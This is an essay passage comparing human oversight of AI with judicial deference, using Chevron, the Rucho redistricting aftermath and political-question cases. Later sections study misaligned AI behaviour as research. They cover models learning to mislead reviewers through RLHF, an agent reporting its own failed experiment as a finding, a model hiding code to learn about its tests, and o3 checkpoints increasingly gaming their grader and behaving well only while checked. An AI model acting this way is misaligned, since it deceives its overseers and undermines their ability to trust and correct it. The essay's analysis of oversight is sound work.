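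The reviewer in the worked example makes a much worse trade by withdrawing from the technical domain. They give up 28 corrections that the AI would have carried out in order to avoid 12 that it would not have.

### Bolder agencies

Approval rates are harder to interpret because the party under review can also respond to a change in oversight. Stiglitz studied this by asking whether US government agencies won more often in court when the official rule required judges to defer to them.

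Earlier researchers often collected cases by searching for opinions that cited the 1984 *Chevron* decision. In Stiglitz's extreme example, judges cite *Chevron* only when they have decided to accept the agency's reading, so agencies win every case in the sample even if they often lose elsewhere. A compliance rate has a similar flaw, because the overseer's choices determine which cases are counted.

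He therefore started from about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts since 1875. A language model picked out roughly 28,000 that involved an agency's reading of a statute, and a second model summarized each one. A classifier trained on the judgments of four law students then predicted from the summaries whether the agency had won, and was right in 84% of test cases.

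Stiglitz compared agencies' win rates across three periods. Until 1937 courts mostly interpreted statutes for themselves, from 1938 to 1983 they sometimes treated an agency's view as binding, and from 1984 *Chevron* applied. Agencies won about 60% of the time in the appeals courts in all three periods. Stiglitz then narrowed the comparison to between 5 and 40 years on either side of each change, and in some versions compared the same judges and agencies before and after. Almost none of the estimated changes in appeals court win rates were distinguishable from zero. For *Chevron*, all but one were also reliably smaller than 5 percentage points, the average gap in win rates between two randomly chosen appeals courts. The Supreme Court results were more mixed, and he gives them less weight because the justices choose their own cases.

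One explanation is that the official rule made little difference to judges. Another is that judges did become more lenient, and agencies responded with bolder readings. In Stiglitz's model, an agency chooses how bold to be on a scale from 0 to 1, and each judge rejects readings bolder than their own limit. The agency wants to be bold but gets nothing if it loses. If judges' limits are spread evenly along the scale, its best choice is 0.5, and it wins half the time.

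Suppose a deferential rule raises every judge's limit by 0.2. The agency would win 70% of its cases if it changed nothing, but it would do best by moving to 0.6, where it wins 60%. It uses half of the extra leniency for bolder readings, so its win rate rises only half as much as it would have if its readings had stayed the same. The rise would be even smaller for an agency that cared more about boldness.

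In this model the win rate still rises somewhat, so Stiglitz thinks a real effect should have left some trace. He leans towards the view that the rule mattered little. The estimates are small even in the first few years, when agencies had little time to adapt, and some are negative. Technically minded agencies with less of a mission to pursue should have gained the most but did not clearly do so. However, nobody can measure how bold 28,000 readings were, and he concedes he cannot rule out the other explanation.

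A steady approval rate for an AI system may likewise mean that the reviewer is as strict as ever, or that the reviewer has become more lenient while the system, or the people instructing it, moved on to riskier work.

### Bounding the missing cases

Win rates also leave out disputes that never produced a court decision. Under a deferential rule, people who expect to lose may not sue, so the weakest challenges never enter the data and agencies seem to win less often than they would if those cases were brought. Stiglitz could calculate how much those disputes might matter, although he could not observe them.

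If agencies won a share *w* of the decided cases and a share *m* of all disputes is missing, their true win rate is lowest if they would have lost every missing case and highest if they would have won every one:

- Lowest: *w*(1 − *m*)
- Highest: *w*(1 − *m*) + *m*

If the observed win rate is 60% and 20% of disputes are missing from the data, the true win rate is between 48% and 68%. Stiglitz considers 20% a reasonable guess, because a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that 80% of its rules over ten years had ended in litigation. Other researchers have suggested that challenges are less common.

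For a change in the rule, he assumes that agencies would have either lost all the missing cases both before and after the change or won them all. If the share of cases missing is the same in both periods, the missing cases barely affect the estimated change. An equal share seems plausible for *Chevron*, since a search found 1,710 appeals decisions involving agencies in 1983 and 1,942 in 1985, which gives no sign that challengers were giving up.

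The range of possible effects widens if the share of missing cases grows. For the change in 1937, Stiglitz reports that a rise in that share from 25% to 40% would put the effect anywhere between −14 and +11 percentage points. The formulas in his appendix allow a range only 15 points wide, or roughly −12 to +3 with win rates near 60%. Under either range, we could not tell from the data whether agencies did better or worse.

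He also gives a harsher test, which assumes that agencies won all the missing cases in one period and lost them all in the other. With 20% missing both before and after *Chevron*, his formulas give a range of about −19 to +21 points. That scenario is very unlikely, but it shows that the reassuring result depends on the missing cases being few and similar in both periods.

A company can apply the same method to its reviewer. In year two of the worked example, nobody has judged any of the 400 technical decisions. Even if the company knew that the other domains contained exactly 90 errors, the technical domain could contain any number from 0 to 400. The correction rate could be anywhere from 16% (78 out of 490) to 87% (78 out of 90). Stiglitz notes that bounds are useless for private lawsuits, because the disputes that never reach judgment vastly outnumber those that do. They are of similarly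 little use to a company whose reviewer has withdrawn from a large domain.

### What a high compliance rate establishes

A high compliance rate is evidence of the reviewer's control over the AI, but not of the reviewer's understanding. An AI system that carries out 78 of 80 corrections is not openly resisting the kinds of correction it has received, which is useful to know about any system that acts on its own.

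Compliance is stronger evidence when obeying is a burden. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from 3 to 30 times the legal limit or more. A later treaty required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, so owners had reason to avoid fitting them, but Downs and colleagues report almost perfect compliance. They attribute much of this to the power of ports to detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. Here the high compliance rate does show that the rule changed behaviour. Similarly, an AI system that redoes a week of work because a reviewer objected gives a company stronger evidence of deference than one that renames a variable.

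The company also has to check what counts as carrying out a correction. Spriggs (1997), in *Explaining federal bureaucratic compliance with Supreme Court opinions*, found that US agencies generally comply with the Court, but sometimes in ways that serve their own interests. An AI system told to make a failing test pass could fix the code or weaken the test, and a simple count would record both as compliance.

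Even a genuine compliance rate applies only to the kinds of correction it was measured on. In the worked example, the AI carries out 49 of 50 routine corrections and 29 of 30 policy corrections in both years, so the company has as much evidence of control over those domains as before. Its latest evidence for the technical domain is from a year ago, when the AI carried out 28 of 40 corrections.

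## What happens in a domain after its overseer withdraws

When the reviewer in the worked example stops judging technical work, the company immediately loses 28 corrections a year. Further losses may follow more slowly, in five stages that can overlap or stop early:

1. Corrections stop, because the overseer no longer overrules anything in the domain.
2. The record of errors stops. An organisation often knows about errors only because somebody corrected them.
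3. The overseer's skill fades for lack of practice.
4. The overseen party adapts to the lack of review.
5. No baseline remains. If the overseer wants to come back, nobody can say how good the work used to be.

Only the first is true by definition. The best court evidence on the others comes from partisan gerrymandering, where the federal courts withdrew openly and on a known date. AI research provides more evidence on lost skill.

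### Congressional districts after 2019

*Rucho v. Common Cause* ended federal lawsuits over partisan gerrymandering in June 2019. The ruling ended little actual oversight, because the Supreme Court had never struck down a map for partisanship and lower courts had only recently begun to.

States normally redraw congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In the summer of 2025, President Trump urged Republicans to redraw them early to protect their slim House majority. By June 2026, ten states with about two in five Americans had new maps (Lieb, 2026, *Republicans won the redistricting battle*). Republicans thought they could gain up to 16 seats from the new maps, and Democrats up to six.

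| State | Seats the party hoped to gain | Origin of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Republicans 5 | Signed in August 2025 |
| Missouri | Republicans 1 | Signed in September 2025 |
| North Carolina | Republicans 1 | Legislature approved it in October 2025 |
| Ohio | Republicans 2 | Mostly Republican panel approved it in October 2025 |
| Florida | Republicans 4 | Signed in May 2026 |
| Tennessee, Louisiana, Alabama | Republicans 1 each | Cleared for use in May and June 2026 |
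| California | Democrats 5 | Voters approved it in November 2025 |
| Utah | Democrats 1 | State judge imposed it in November 2025 |

Only nine of the ten states used their new maps in November 2026, because courts blocked Missouri's. Most of the maps were openly partisan projects, though Ohio's and Utah's were partial exceptions. Ohio's constitution required a new map, and Utah's new map followed a successful lawsuit against the old one (Cameron, 2026, *Why Republican redistricting flopped*).

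No federal court could order any of these states to undo a partisan gerrymander, so no state could disobey such an order. The compliance rate would be undefined (0 divided by 0), as it was for the technical domain in the worked example.

North Carolina's own Supreme Court also withdrew, and the effect is easier to see there. Trende (2026), in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, recounts that the court struck down the state's map as a partisan gerrymander in 2022 and imposed one drawn by court-appointed experts. Each party won seven seats under that map. The court then reversed itself and declared the issue nonjusticiable. The legislature drew a map that gave Republicans ten seats and Democrats four, and later drew another designed to give Republicans eleven. The redraw probably explains much of the swing from 7–7 to 10–4, since the swing came straight after it, though voters'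 preferences also change between elections.

Outsiders, however, continued to record errors, because boundaries and election results are public. For example, the Associated Press calculated in an analysis published in the Sentinel Colorado that Republicans won nearly two more of Texas's 38 seats in 2024 than their share of the vote would suggest. An AI system's database changes are usually visible only to the company that uses it, so if the company's reviewer stops looking, there may be no outsiders to continue the record.

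### What the new maps changed

Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 House seats in November 2026, and many commentators concluded that the Republican maps had backfired. Aaron Blake of CNN, quoted in Political Wire's *What the GOP Gerrymandering Backfire Means for 2028* (2026), reported that Republicans had won only 2 of the 15 districts they targeted, with a runoff still to come in Louisiana, and thought the effort had cost them seats overall. Hammann and Birenbaum (2026) reported in *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation* that Republicans flipped one of their five targets in Texas and lost two seats they already held. In North Carolina, six Republicans were trailing in districts drawn for their party, which would leave Democrats with ten of the 14 seats.

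To find out what the new maps changed, an analyst has to estimate how the same voters would have filled the seats under the old boundaries. Counting targets won or lost only compares the result with the party's hopes. Rakich (2026) made the estimate in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, written for Votebeat, a nonpartisan news organisation that covers elections. He found Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. The new maps helped them in Texas and Florida, and North Carolina's may have hurt them. A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), likewise found that only North Carolina's map seemed to have backfired, and only barely.

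But many of the old maps were gerrymanders too. The Times also considered what would have happened if every state had used a map drawn without regard to party. Democrats might have won nearly 20 more districts in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone, and come close to two-thirds of the House. How much Republicans gained therefore depends heavily on the baseline. The new maps helped them less than they had planned and only modestly compared with the old maps, but gerrymandering as a whole helped them greatly compared with neutral maps.

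These estimates are also less certain than they look, because adding up the new votes within the old boundaries cannot show how people would have voted in the old districts. Trende points out that an incumbent might have faced a different challenger in the old district, and that new boundaries give incumbents voters who do not know them. In one Texas district, the share of Trump-inclined voters stayed the same, but about three in five voting-age residents were new, and the Republican incumbent lost (Associated Press' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (2026)).

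### Rucho, Callais and presidential pressure

Not all of this can be attributed to *Rucho*. The decision had been in force for six years before the wave of early redrawing began. In 2024 more states had tilted maps than in either of the two previous presidential elections, but the Associated Press found that the tilts roughly cancelled out, leaving Democrats about half a seat better off nationally. Rasmussen Reports' *The 2026 House map is no more favorable to Republicans* finds that the 2026 map leans no further towards Republicans than the 2018 map, which predates *Rucho*.

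Presidential pressure explains the timing better. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) estimated that Democrats would have needed to beat their 2024 presidential margin by 3.1 points to win the House under the earlier maps, and by 4.9 points under those in place by June 2026. Most of the states that caused this shift redrew their maps after Trump asked Republicans to act.

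A second court decision contributed. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026), the Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection of districts where most voters are Black. In *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump’s Gerrymandering Scheme*, a memo from the Democratic Party's redistricting organisation, Bisognano (2026) attributes the new maps in Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee to that ruling. Those maps account for three of the 16 seats Republicans hoped to gain. Nine more came from maps that Texas, Missouri, North Carolina and Ohio adopted in 2025, so *Callais* cannot explain them. Florida's four are harder to classify, because the governor signed that map in May 2026, soon after the ruling, but the state was also responding to the President's campaign.

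*Rucho* contributed by removing a way to challenge the maps. Without that decision, challengers could have gone to federal court with the test lower courts had been using and with public statements about what the maps were for, though nobody can know whether they would have won.

*Rucho* also affects cases about race. In much of the South most Black voters support Democrats, so a legislature accused of targeting Black voters can reply that it was targeting Democrats, which no federal court will now forbid. In *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), the Supreme Court required challengers to separate racial motives from partisan ones. An overseer who withdraws from one domain can weaken review in an overlapping one. If a reviewer approves every technical change, an AI system's decision about who may see medical records could escape review because it takes the form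 of a change to database permissions.

Some evidence suggests that mapmakers have become more open about their partisan aims. Call the Map's *The House Always Wins* (2026) describes a September 2011 e-mail in which the head of the House speaker's political operation asked Ohio's mapmakers to move a company's headquarters into a particular district. One of them agreed eight minutes later, and the public learned of the exchange only through records requests. In 2025, the President publicly asked Texas for five seats. However, North Carolina's Republican leaders had announced their partisan aims in 2016, three years before *Rucho*, so the decision cannot be the only reason for the change. It is hard to prove that mapmakers changed because oversight did, just as it is hard to prove that deferential courts lead agencies to write bolder rules.

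### The checks that remained

The majority in *Rucho* suggested that state courts could still act, and some did. In Utah, a lawsuit in state court led to a map with a Democratic-leaning district around Salt Lake City. In Virginia, the state Supreme Court threw out a map that voters had approved in April 2026 and that could have given Democrats up to four more seats. The court ruled on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the map was too partisan. *Democrats now have to win the House vote by 4 points* (Morris, 2026) reports that the court found the referendum had broken a constitutional rule that depended on when a general election takes place.

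Some legislatures also refused to take part. Lieb reports that Republicans in Kansas and Democrats in Illinois resisted pressure from their own parties, and that new maps passed the lower house in Indiana, South Carolina and Maryland but failed in the upper house.

Voters were a less consistent check. Missouri voters rejected their state's map, while California voters approved one drawn to help Democrats in response to Texas. In November 2026, voters also punished Republicans, who had redrawn the most maps. Wolf (2026), in *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet*, counts seven states where Democratic victories prevent Republicans from passing new maps in 2027. A political scientist interviewed by Lee (2026), in *What Democrats’ Sweeping Midterm Wins Could Mean for the Redistricting Battle*, expects Republicans to be more reluctant to redraw maps mid-decade.

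It took a landslide to produce this result. The Associated Press estimated that Trump would have won over 54% of the 2024 vote in all but one of the districts Republicans had redrawn to gain. Justin Levitt, a law professor who studies redistricting, told the AP that such districts are relatively safe in normal times. Elections are also an awkward check on gerrymandering, because a successful gerrymander makes it harder for voters to remove the people who drew it.

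An overseer may withdraw even when it believes that no other check works. In *bin Ali Jaber v. United States* (2017), relatives of two men killed by an American drone strike in Yemen in 2012 asked a federal court to declare the strike unlawful. One of the men was an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda. The appeals court in Washington held that this was a political question because judges would have to second-guess a military decision. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the court's opinion and a separate one, in which she asked who would check this power if judges would not. She called oversight by Congress "a joke" and found very little effective oversight inside the executive branch.

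Her two opinions are consistent. If judges cannot assess a drone strike, they are no better able to do so when congressional committees fail. Competence-based deference therefore does not itself prevent a domain from being left without an overseer. Likewise, a reviewer may stop judging database changes they do not understand even though they know nobody else is checking them.

### Loss of reviewing skill

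Federal judges show no sign of having forgotten how to assess a districting map, and experts still produce the comparison maps. The evidence that skills fade comes from automation.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers who automate a process usually leave a human operator to watch it and take over if something goes wrong. Taking over is the hardest part of the job because the process is behaving abnormally, yet the operator no longer gets daily practice at running it. The first operators can draw on years of running the process by hand, but their successors never had that experience. Bainbridge also noted that people struggle to pay attention for long to a display on which almost nothing happens.

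Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same irony applies to AI agents. The damage should be greatest for what Gaube and colleagues call handover, in which a person takes over a task because the AI has failed or reached the limit of its competence. That person has to produce good work, often mid-task and at short notice, rather than just recognise it well enough to spot errors.

The most direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a heavier workload or a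 different mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Still, these doctors were experienced and continued to do some examinations unaided, whereas a reviewer who has withdrawn from a domain gets no such practice.

People can also fail to acquire a skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. In a quiz soon afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is much of a reviewer's work. The experiment covered only one short session, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last.

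Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with AI show weaker connectivity between brain regions. This is the weakest of the three findings here, because it may only show that people make less effort when they have help, not that they can't manage without it.

One objection is that these effects will shrink as people get used to AI, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine assess results, while people using an agent must follow a plan as it unfolds so they can authorise its actions. They add that agents are improving faster than people can adapt. Adapting to agents may therefore be harder, but only studies that follow reviewers over several years could show whether people do adapt. None of the experiments measured people who had stopped reviewing a domain and later tried to start again.

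### How approvals can become training data

The overseen party can adapt without intending to if developers train an AI system on its reviewers' decisions. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could happen:

1. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by whether users complete tasks or express disapproval.
2. A tired or unqualified reviewer approves work quickly, provided that the explanation reads well.
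3. The developer records the approval as a success.
4. Training makes the system more likely to produce whatever earned approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
5. Such output gives the next reviewer fewer reasons to stop and look, so reviewing gets worse and the cycle repeats.

This outcome can arise without anyone wanting it, whenever a developer rewards approval as a substitute for correct work and approval doesn't match correctness.

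The reviewer's behaviour changes what training would favour. Suppose, for example, that a model can present its work in a candid version that lists its doubts or a polished version that confidently reports success. Of every 100 outputs, 4 are wrong in the candid version and 12 in the polished one. An attentive reviewer catches three-quarters of the errors in both versions, but also mistakenly refuses 4 correct candid outputs, because the listed doubts are worrying, and 1 correct polished output. A reviewer who skims makes the same mistaken refusals but catches no errors.

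| Reviewer | Candid outputs approved, per 100 | Polished outputs approved, per 100 | Version that training would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 93 | 90 | Candid |
| Skims | 96 | 99 | Polished |
| Approves everything | 100 | 100 | Neither |

A reviewer who skims does more damage to training than one who approves everything, because skimming rewards the version with three times as many errors. When a reviewer approves everything, every output earns the same reward, so the model can't learn from approval which version is better, and other incentives, such as speed, determine which one it learns to produce.

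Complete withdrawal could still distort training if the developer compares domains. If a system's technical decisions always receive approval but its policy decisions sometimes do not, the system has an incentive to present policy choices as technical details.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and their paper presents an argument, not an experiment. Researchers have observed parts of the loop. Users tend to prefer and trust models that agree with them, and in tests some agents have concealed failures by fabricating files or substituting sources. The closest experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in which people had only a few minutes to check models' answers. After training on signals meant to stand in for human approval, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more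 often.

The experiment supports the step from rewarding approval to producing errors that people miss. It did not feed those people's mistakes back into another round of training, so it did not test whether the cycle repeats and grows. It is also unclear how much developers rely on ordinary users' approvals. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards training models on feedback from other AI systems, which they see as a further loss of human correction. That shift would also weaken this loop, because careless approvals do not harm training if developers don't train on them.

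### Returning without a baseline

Suppose the company in the worked example asks its reviewer to resume checking technical decisions in year four. In year one, the reviewer issued 40 technical corrections, and there were 60 real errors. This time the reviewer issues 20 corrections.

The AI may now make only 30 technical errors, of which the reviewer still catches two-thirds. Or it may still make 60, while the reviewer, after two years without practice, catches only one-third. The company sees 20 corrections in both cases, but 10 errors get through in the first and 40 in the second. If training has made the errors harder to spot, the reviewer's catch rate could have fallen without any loss of skill. The company can't tell from its year-one figures which of these happened, because by year four it is probably using a different model for different work.

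Courts have returned to a domain after a long absence, as the Supreme Court did with unequal electoral districts in *Baker v. Carr*. The government had kept taking a census every ten years, so Tennessee's voters could show how unequal their districts' populations had become. A company whose only record of technical errors was its reviewer's corrections has no comparable record for the period after the reviewer withdrew.

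## Whether reviewers should withdraw, and how they differ from courts

A company might accept the losses that follow a withdrawal if its reviewer's corrections were doing more harm than good. The case for withdrawing from a domain rests on four premises:

1. In this domain, the system is right more often than the reviewer.
2. Quality falls when the less accurate party overrules the more accurate one.
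3. The evidence for the system's accuracy comes from something other than the reviewer's approval.
4. The system uses its skill for the ends the reviewer is there to protect.

If all four conditions hold, the reviewer should stop overruling the system in that domain. A reviewer who believes the system knows more about the domain than they do has addressed only the first condition.

### Whether the system is right more often

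A system doesn't have to be very good to beat a reviewer working outside their own field. It can also beat people who have stopped paying attention, as Anthropic's classifier did when it caught far more dangerous commands than human testers. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, now partly automates a basic charting task. Epoch left that task out when it tested AI models on its staff's regular work, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

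The models did less well on the rest of the work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The two best, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment.

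Epoch tested six newer models in November and graded them by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The ranking of models also changes with the domain. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

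Despite these results, the first premise may still hold for some reviewers. Epoch judged the models by the standard of people doing their own jobs, and a reviewer with no training in data analysis might meet far fewer than 65% of the requirements. But a reviewer cannot infer a system's accuracy in one domain from its general reputation.

Even an accurate figure for the whole domain can mislead. Suppose a system gets 970 of 1,000 database decisions right and the reviewer would get 920 right. In 100 of these decisions, the answer depends on how the company's staff use the data. The system gets 25 of those wrong, and the reviewer would get only 10 wrong. If the reviewer withdraws from the whole domain, 30 errors remain. If the reviewer decides those 100 cases and leaves the others to the system, 15 remain.

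This works only if the reviewer can recognise the unusual cases, which may be getting harder. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the model often works at an expert's level but still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. He finds the gaps harder to describe now that they no longer consist of simple errors. When nobody can tell in advance which cases the system handles badly, the reviewer can rely only on average performance, which is better for the system here.

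### Whether a less accurate reviewer can still help

For yes-or-no decisions, there is a short proof that a less accurate reviewer does harm by overruling the system whenever they disagree. Let *a* be the share of decisions the system gets right, *r* the share the reviewer gets right, and *b* the share both get right. In every disagreement exactly one of them is right. The system is right and the reviewer wrong in *a* − *b* of all decisions, and the reverse is true in *r* − *b*. A reviewer who always overrules gains *r* − *b* and loses *a* − *b*, so accuracy falls by:

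*a* − *r*

As with the duplicate tax return, the reviewer can instead treat a disagreement as a reason to look again. Suppose the system gets 50 out of 1,000 decisions wrong and the reviewer gets 100 wrong. Whenever they disagree, somebody checks again, perhaps by running more tests or asking a colleague, and gets the answer right 80% of the time. The number of errors left depends on whether the reviewer and the system tend to make the same mistakes.

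| Per 1,000 decisions | Errors unrelated | Errors mostly shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 5 | 40 |
| Only the system wrong | 45 | 10 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 95 | 60 |
| Errors left if the reviewer never overrules | 50 | 50 |
| Errors left if the reviewer always overrules | 100 | 100 |
| Errors left if a closer look settles disagreements | 33 | 54 |

When the errors are unrelated, a reviewer who is wrong twice as often as the system still helps remove a third of its errors. The closer look at their 140 disagreements reduces errors only if it is right more than about 68% of the time. When the errors are mostly shared, that threshold rises to about 86%, and even a perfect closer look could remove only 10 errors.

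In Epoch's October tests, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer less skilled at running such experiments might still have caught the error by asking why so many answers were missing.

A defender of withdrawal could reply that real reviewers' errors are rarely independent of the system's, because reviewers usually read its explanation before forming a view. The professional analysts in Anthropic's study mostly went along with an agent whose preferences were random. Closer looks also cost money. In the favourable case above, the company pays for 140 of them to prevent 17 errors, which is worthwhile only if the errors are costly. Still, the second premise is true only of a reviewer who too readily replaces the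 system's answer with their own. It gives that reviewer a reason to change how they respond to disagreements, but not to stop looking for them.

### Where the evidence of accuracy comes from

The third premise prevents a circular argument. Suppose a company trusts its system because the reviewer approved 97% of the system's work, and the reviewer approved the work because they trusted the system. Neither has any evidence that the work was right. Evidence could come from tests with known answers, later outcomes, or experts who grade the work by hand, as Epoch did.

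However, a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of models that reasoned that a stated preference was a trap and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is. The paper also describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about the tests it would face. The cheating rate METR detected was the highest it had recorded for any public model in that set-up.

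A company can reduce this problem by grading a sample of real work after the system has finished it. But the grader must be able to recognize a right answer, which takes the competence the reviewer lacks. Another AI model is a doubtful substitute, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

The evidence also goes out of date, because a test measures one version of a system on one kind of work, and companies replace their models every few months or even weeks. The new version is usually better on average but may be worse at something the company relies on. If a reviewer withdrew on the basis of last year's tests, the premise is no longer satisfied, even if it was true at the time.

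### Whether the system serves the right ends

Most of the time, a skilled system does what its users want. Developers try to reward useful work, so a system that pursues the reward usually acts like one that pursues its users' aims. This is the best support for the fourth premise, but it also means that a company cannot tell from good behaviour in ordinary work which kind of system it has.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to separate the two. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

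The method has three steps:

1. Make two copies of the same version of the model.
2. Train the copies further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences.
3. Give both copies a task in which they must either break a promise to a supervisor or leave the task unfinished, and compare how often they break it.

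A model that follows the grader should break the promise more often when it believes the grader rewards finishing. The researchers give the model beliefs about both the grader and its developers because, if the documents described only the grader, a model trying to please its developers might assume they wanted what the grader rewards.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
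|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also used harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or company leaders. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and company leaders, the results changed much less during training. This makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

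These were unfinished versions of one model, so the figures don't describe a product that a company would use. The tests covered only coding, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. Safety training might reduce the problem, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard methods will remove it. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward, so training has nothing to correct.

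The researchers count a monitor that watches a deployed system as a grader, and a human reviewer could act as one too. If a system behaves well because somebody checks its work, it may stop behaving well when the checks stop. The fourth premise could then be true until the reviewer acted on it by withdrawing, and a good record under review would be poor evidence of how the system would behave without it.

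If independent tests confirm that customers' records stay private, it hardly matters to the company whether the system was pursuing privacy or a high score. For results the tests don't cover, the company depends on the system's goals, and a more skilled system can do more damage if those goals are wrong. The reviewer can't run the researchers' experiment to find out, because it requires retraining copies of the model, which usually only the developer can do.

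The four premises therefore give the reviewer good reason to stop replacing the system's answers with their own where recent, independent tests show that the system does better. They do not show that the reviewer should withdraw. The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, and it may depend on the reviewer continuing to check.

### How reviewers differ from courts

A court that finds a political question usually leaves it to people whom voters can remove. Nobody elects an AI system, and its developer answers mainly to customers and investors. The contrast is weaker in *Chevron*, where judges deferred to unelected agency officials, and in *Rucho*, where the politicians who gained from the ruling had drawn districts that made them harder to remove. Even so, an elected President appoints the heads of agencies, and a party can lose an election despite its own map.

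Courts also publish their reasons, though not always fully. Justice Kagan could answer Chief Justice Roberts point by point in *Rucho* because he had set out why he thought no standard would work. But in 1988, Mulhern's *In Defense of the Political Question Doctrine* found that most lower-court decisions on the doctrine did little more than cite *Baker v. Carr*. Some lower courts refused to decide whether the Vietnam War was constitutional, and the Supreme Court never addressed the question in a reasoned opinion. It declined to hear some of the appeals, which it can do without giving reasons, and affirmed one decision without an opinion. Still, anyone could see that the question had been raised and that the courts had not answered it, whereas a reviewer who silently withdraws may leave no sign that there was a question.

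The other party's competence also changes much faster in AI. Congress is probably about as able to supervise the National Guard now as it was when the Supreme Court decided *Gilligan* in 1973. When an Epoch researcher first tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. The best average score on Epoch's later tests was 65% in October 2026 and 82% in November, if the two rounds are comparable. A reviewer who compares their competence with the system's may have to repeat the comparison within weeks.

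That speed could also lengthen the list of domains from which reviewers withdraw, whereas federal courts have added to their own list slowly. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over each task as AI reaches the human standard for it. Even if each handover is sensible, the total could still be a problem, because people review less after each one and fewer of them know enough to notice a fault that runs across several domains.

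One large advantage of overseeing AI rather than a legislature is that people can experiment on it. A company can give the same system the same task 100 times, change one fact in the instructions, or compare this month's version with last month's. Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader. A court cannot compare two identical Congresses, only one of which expects judges to review its laws, and Schroeder had only past German legislation to work from.

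Reviewers have less excuse than judges for saying that no manageable standard exists, since an organisation can often pay to develop one. However, thousands of copies of a reviewing model can make the same mistake on the same day, whereas a mistaken district judge affects only the cases in one courtroom until an appeals court steps in.

### Abdication or restraint

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether courts that decline to decide political questions are abandoning their duty or recognising its limits. Martin Redish, whose work Mulhern describes and criticises, called this practice abdication. He objected mainly that it let Congress or the President continue conduct that might be unconstitutional without any judge examining it. He thought no benefit of the doctrine could outweigh that moral harm.

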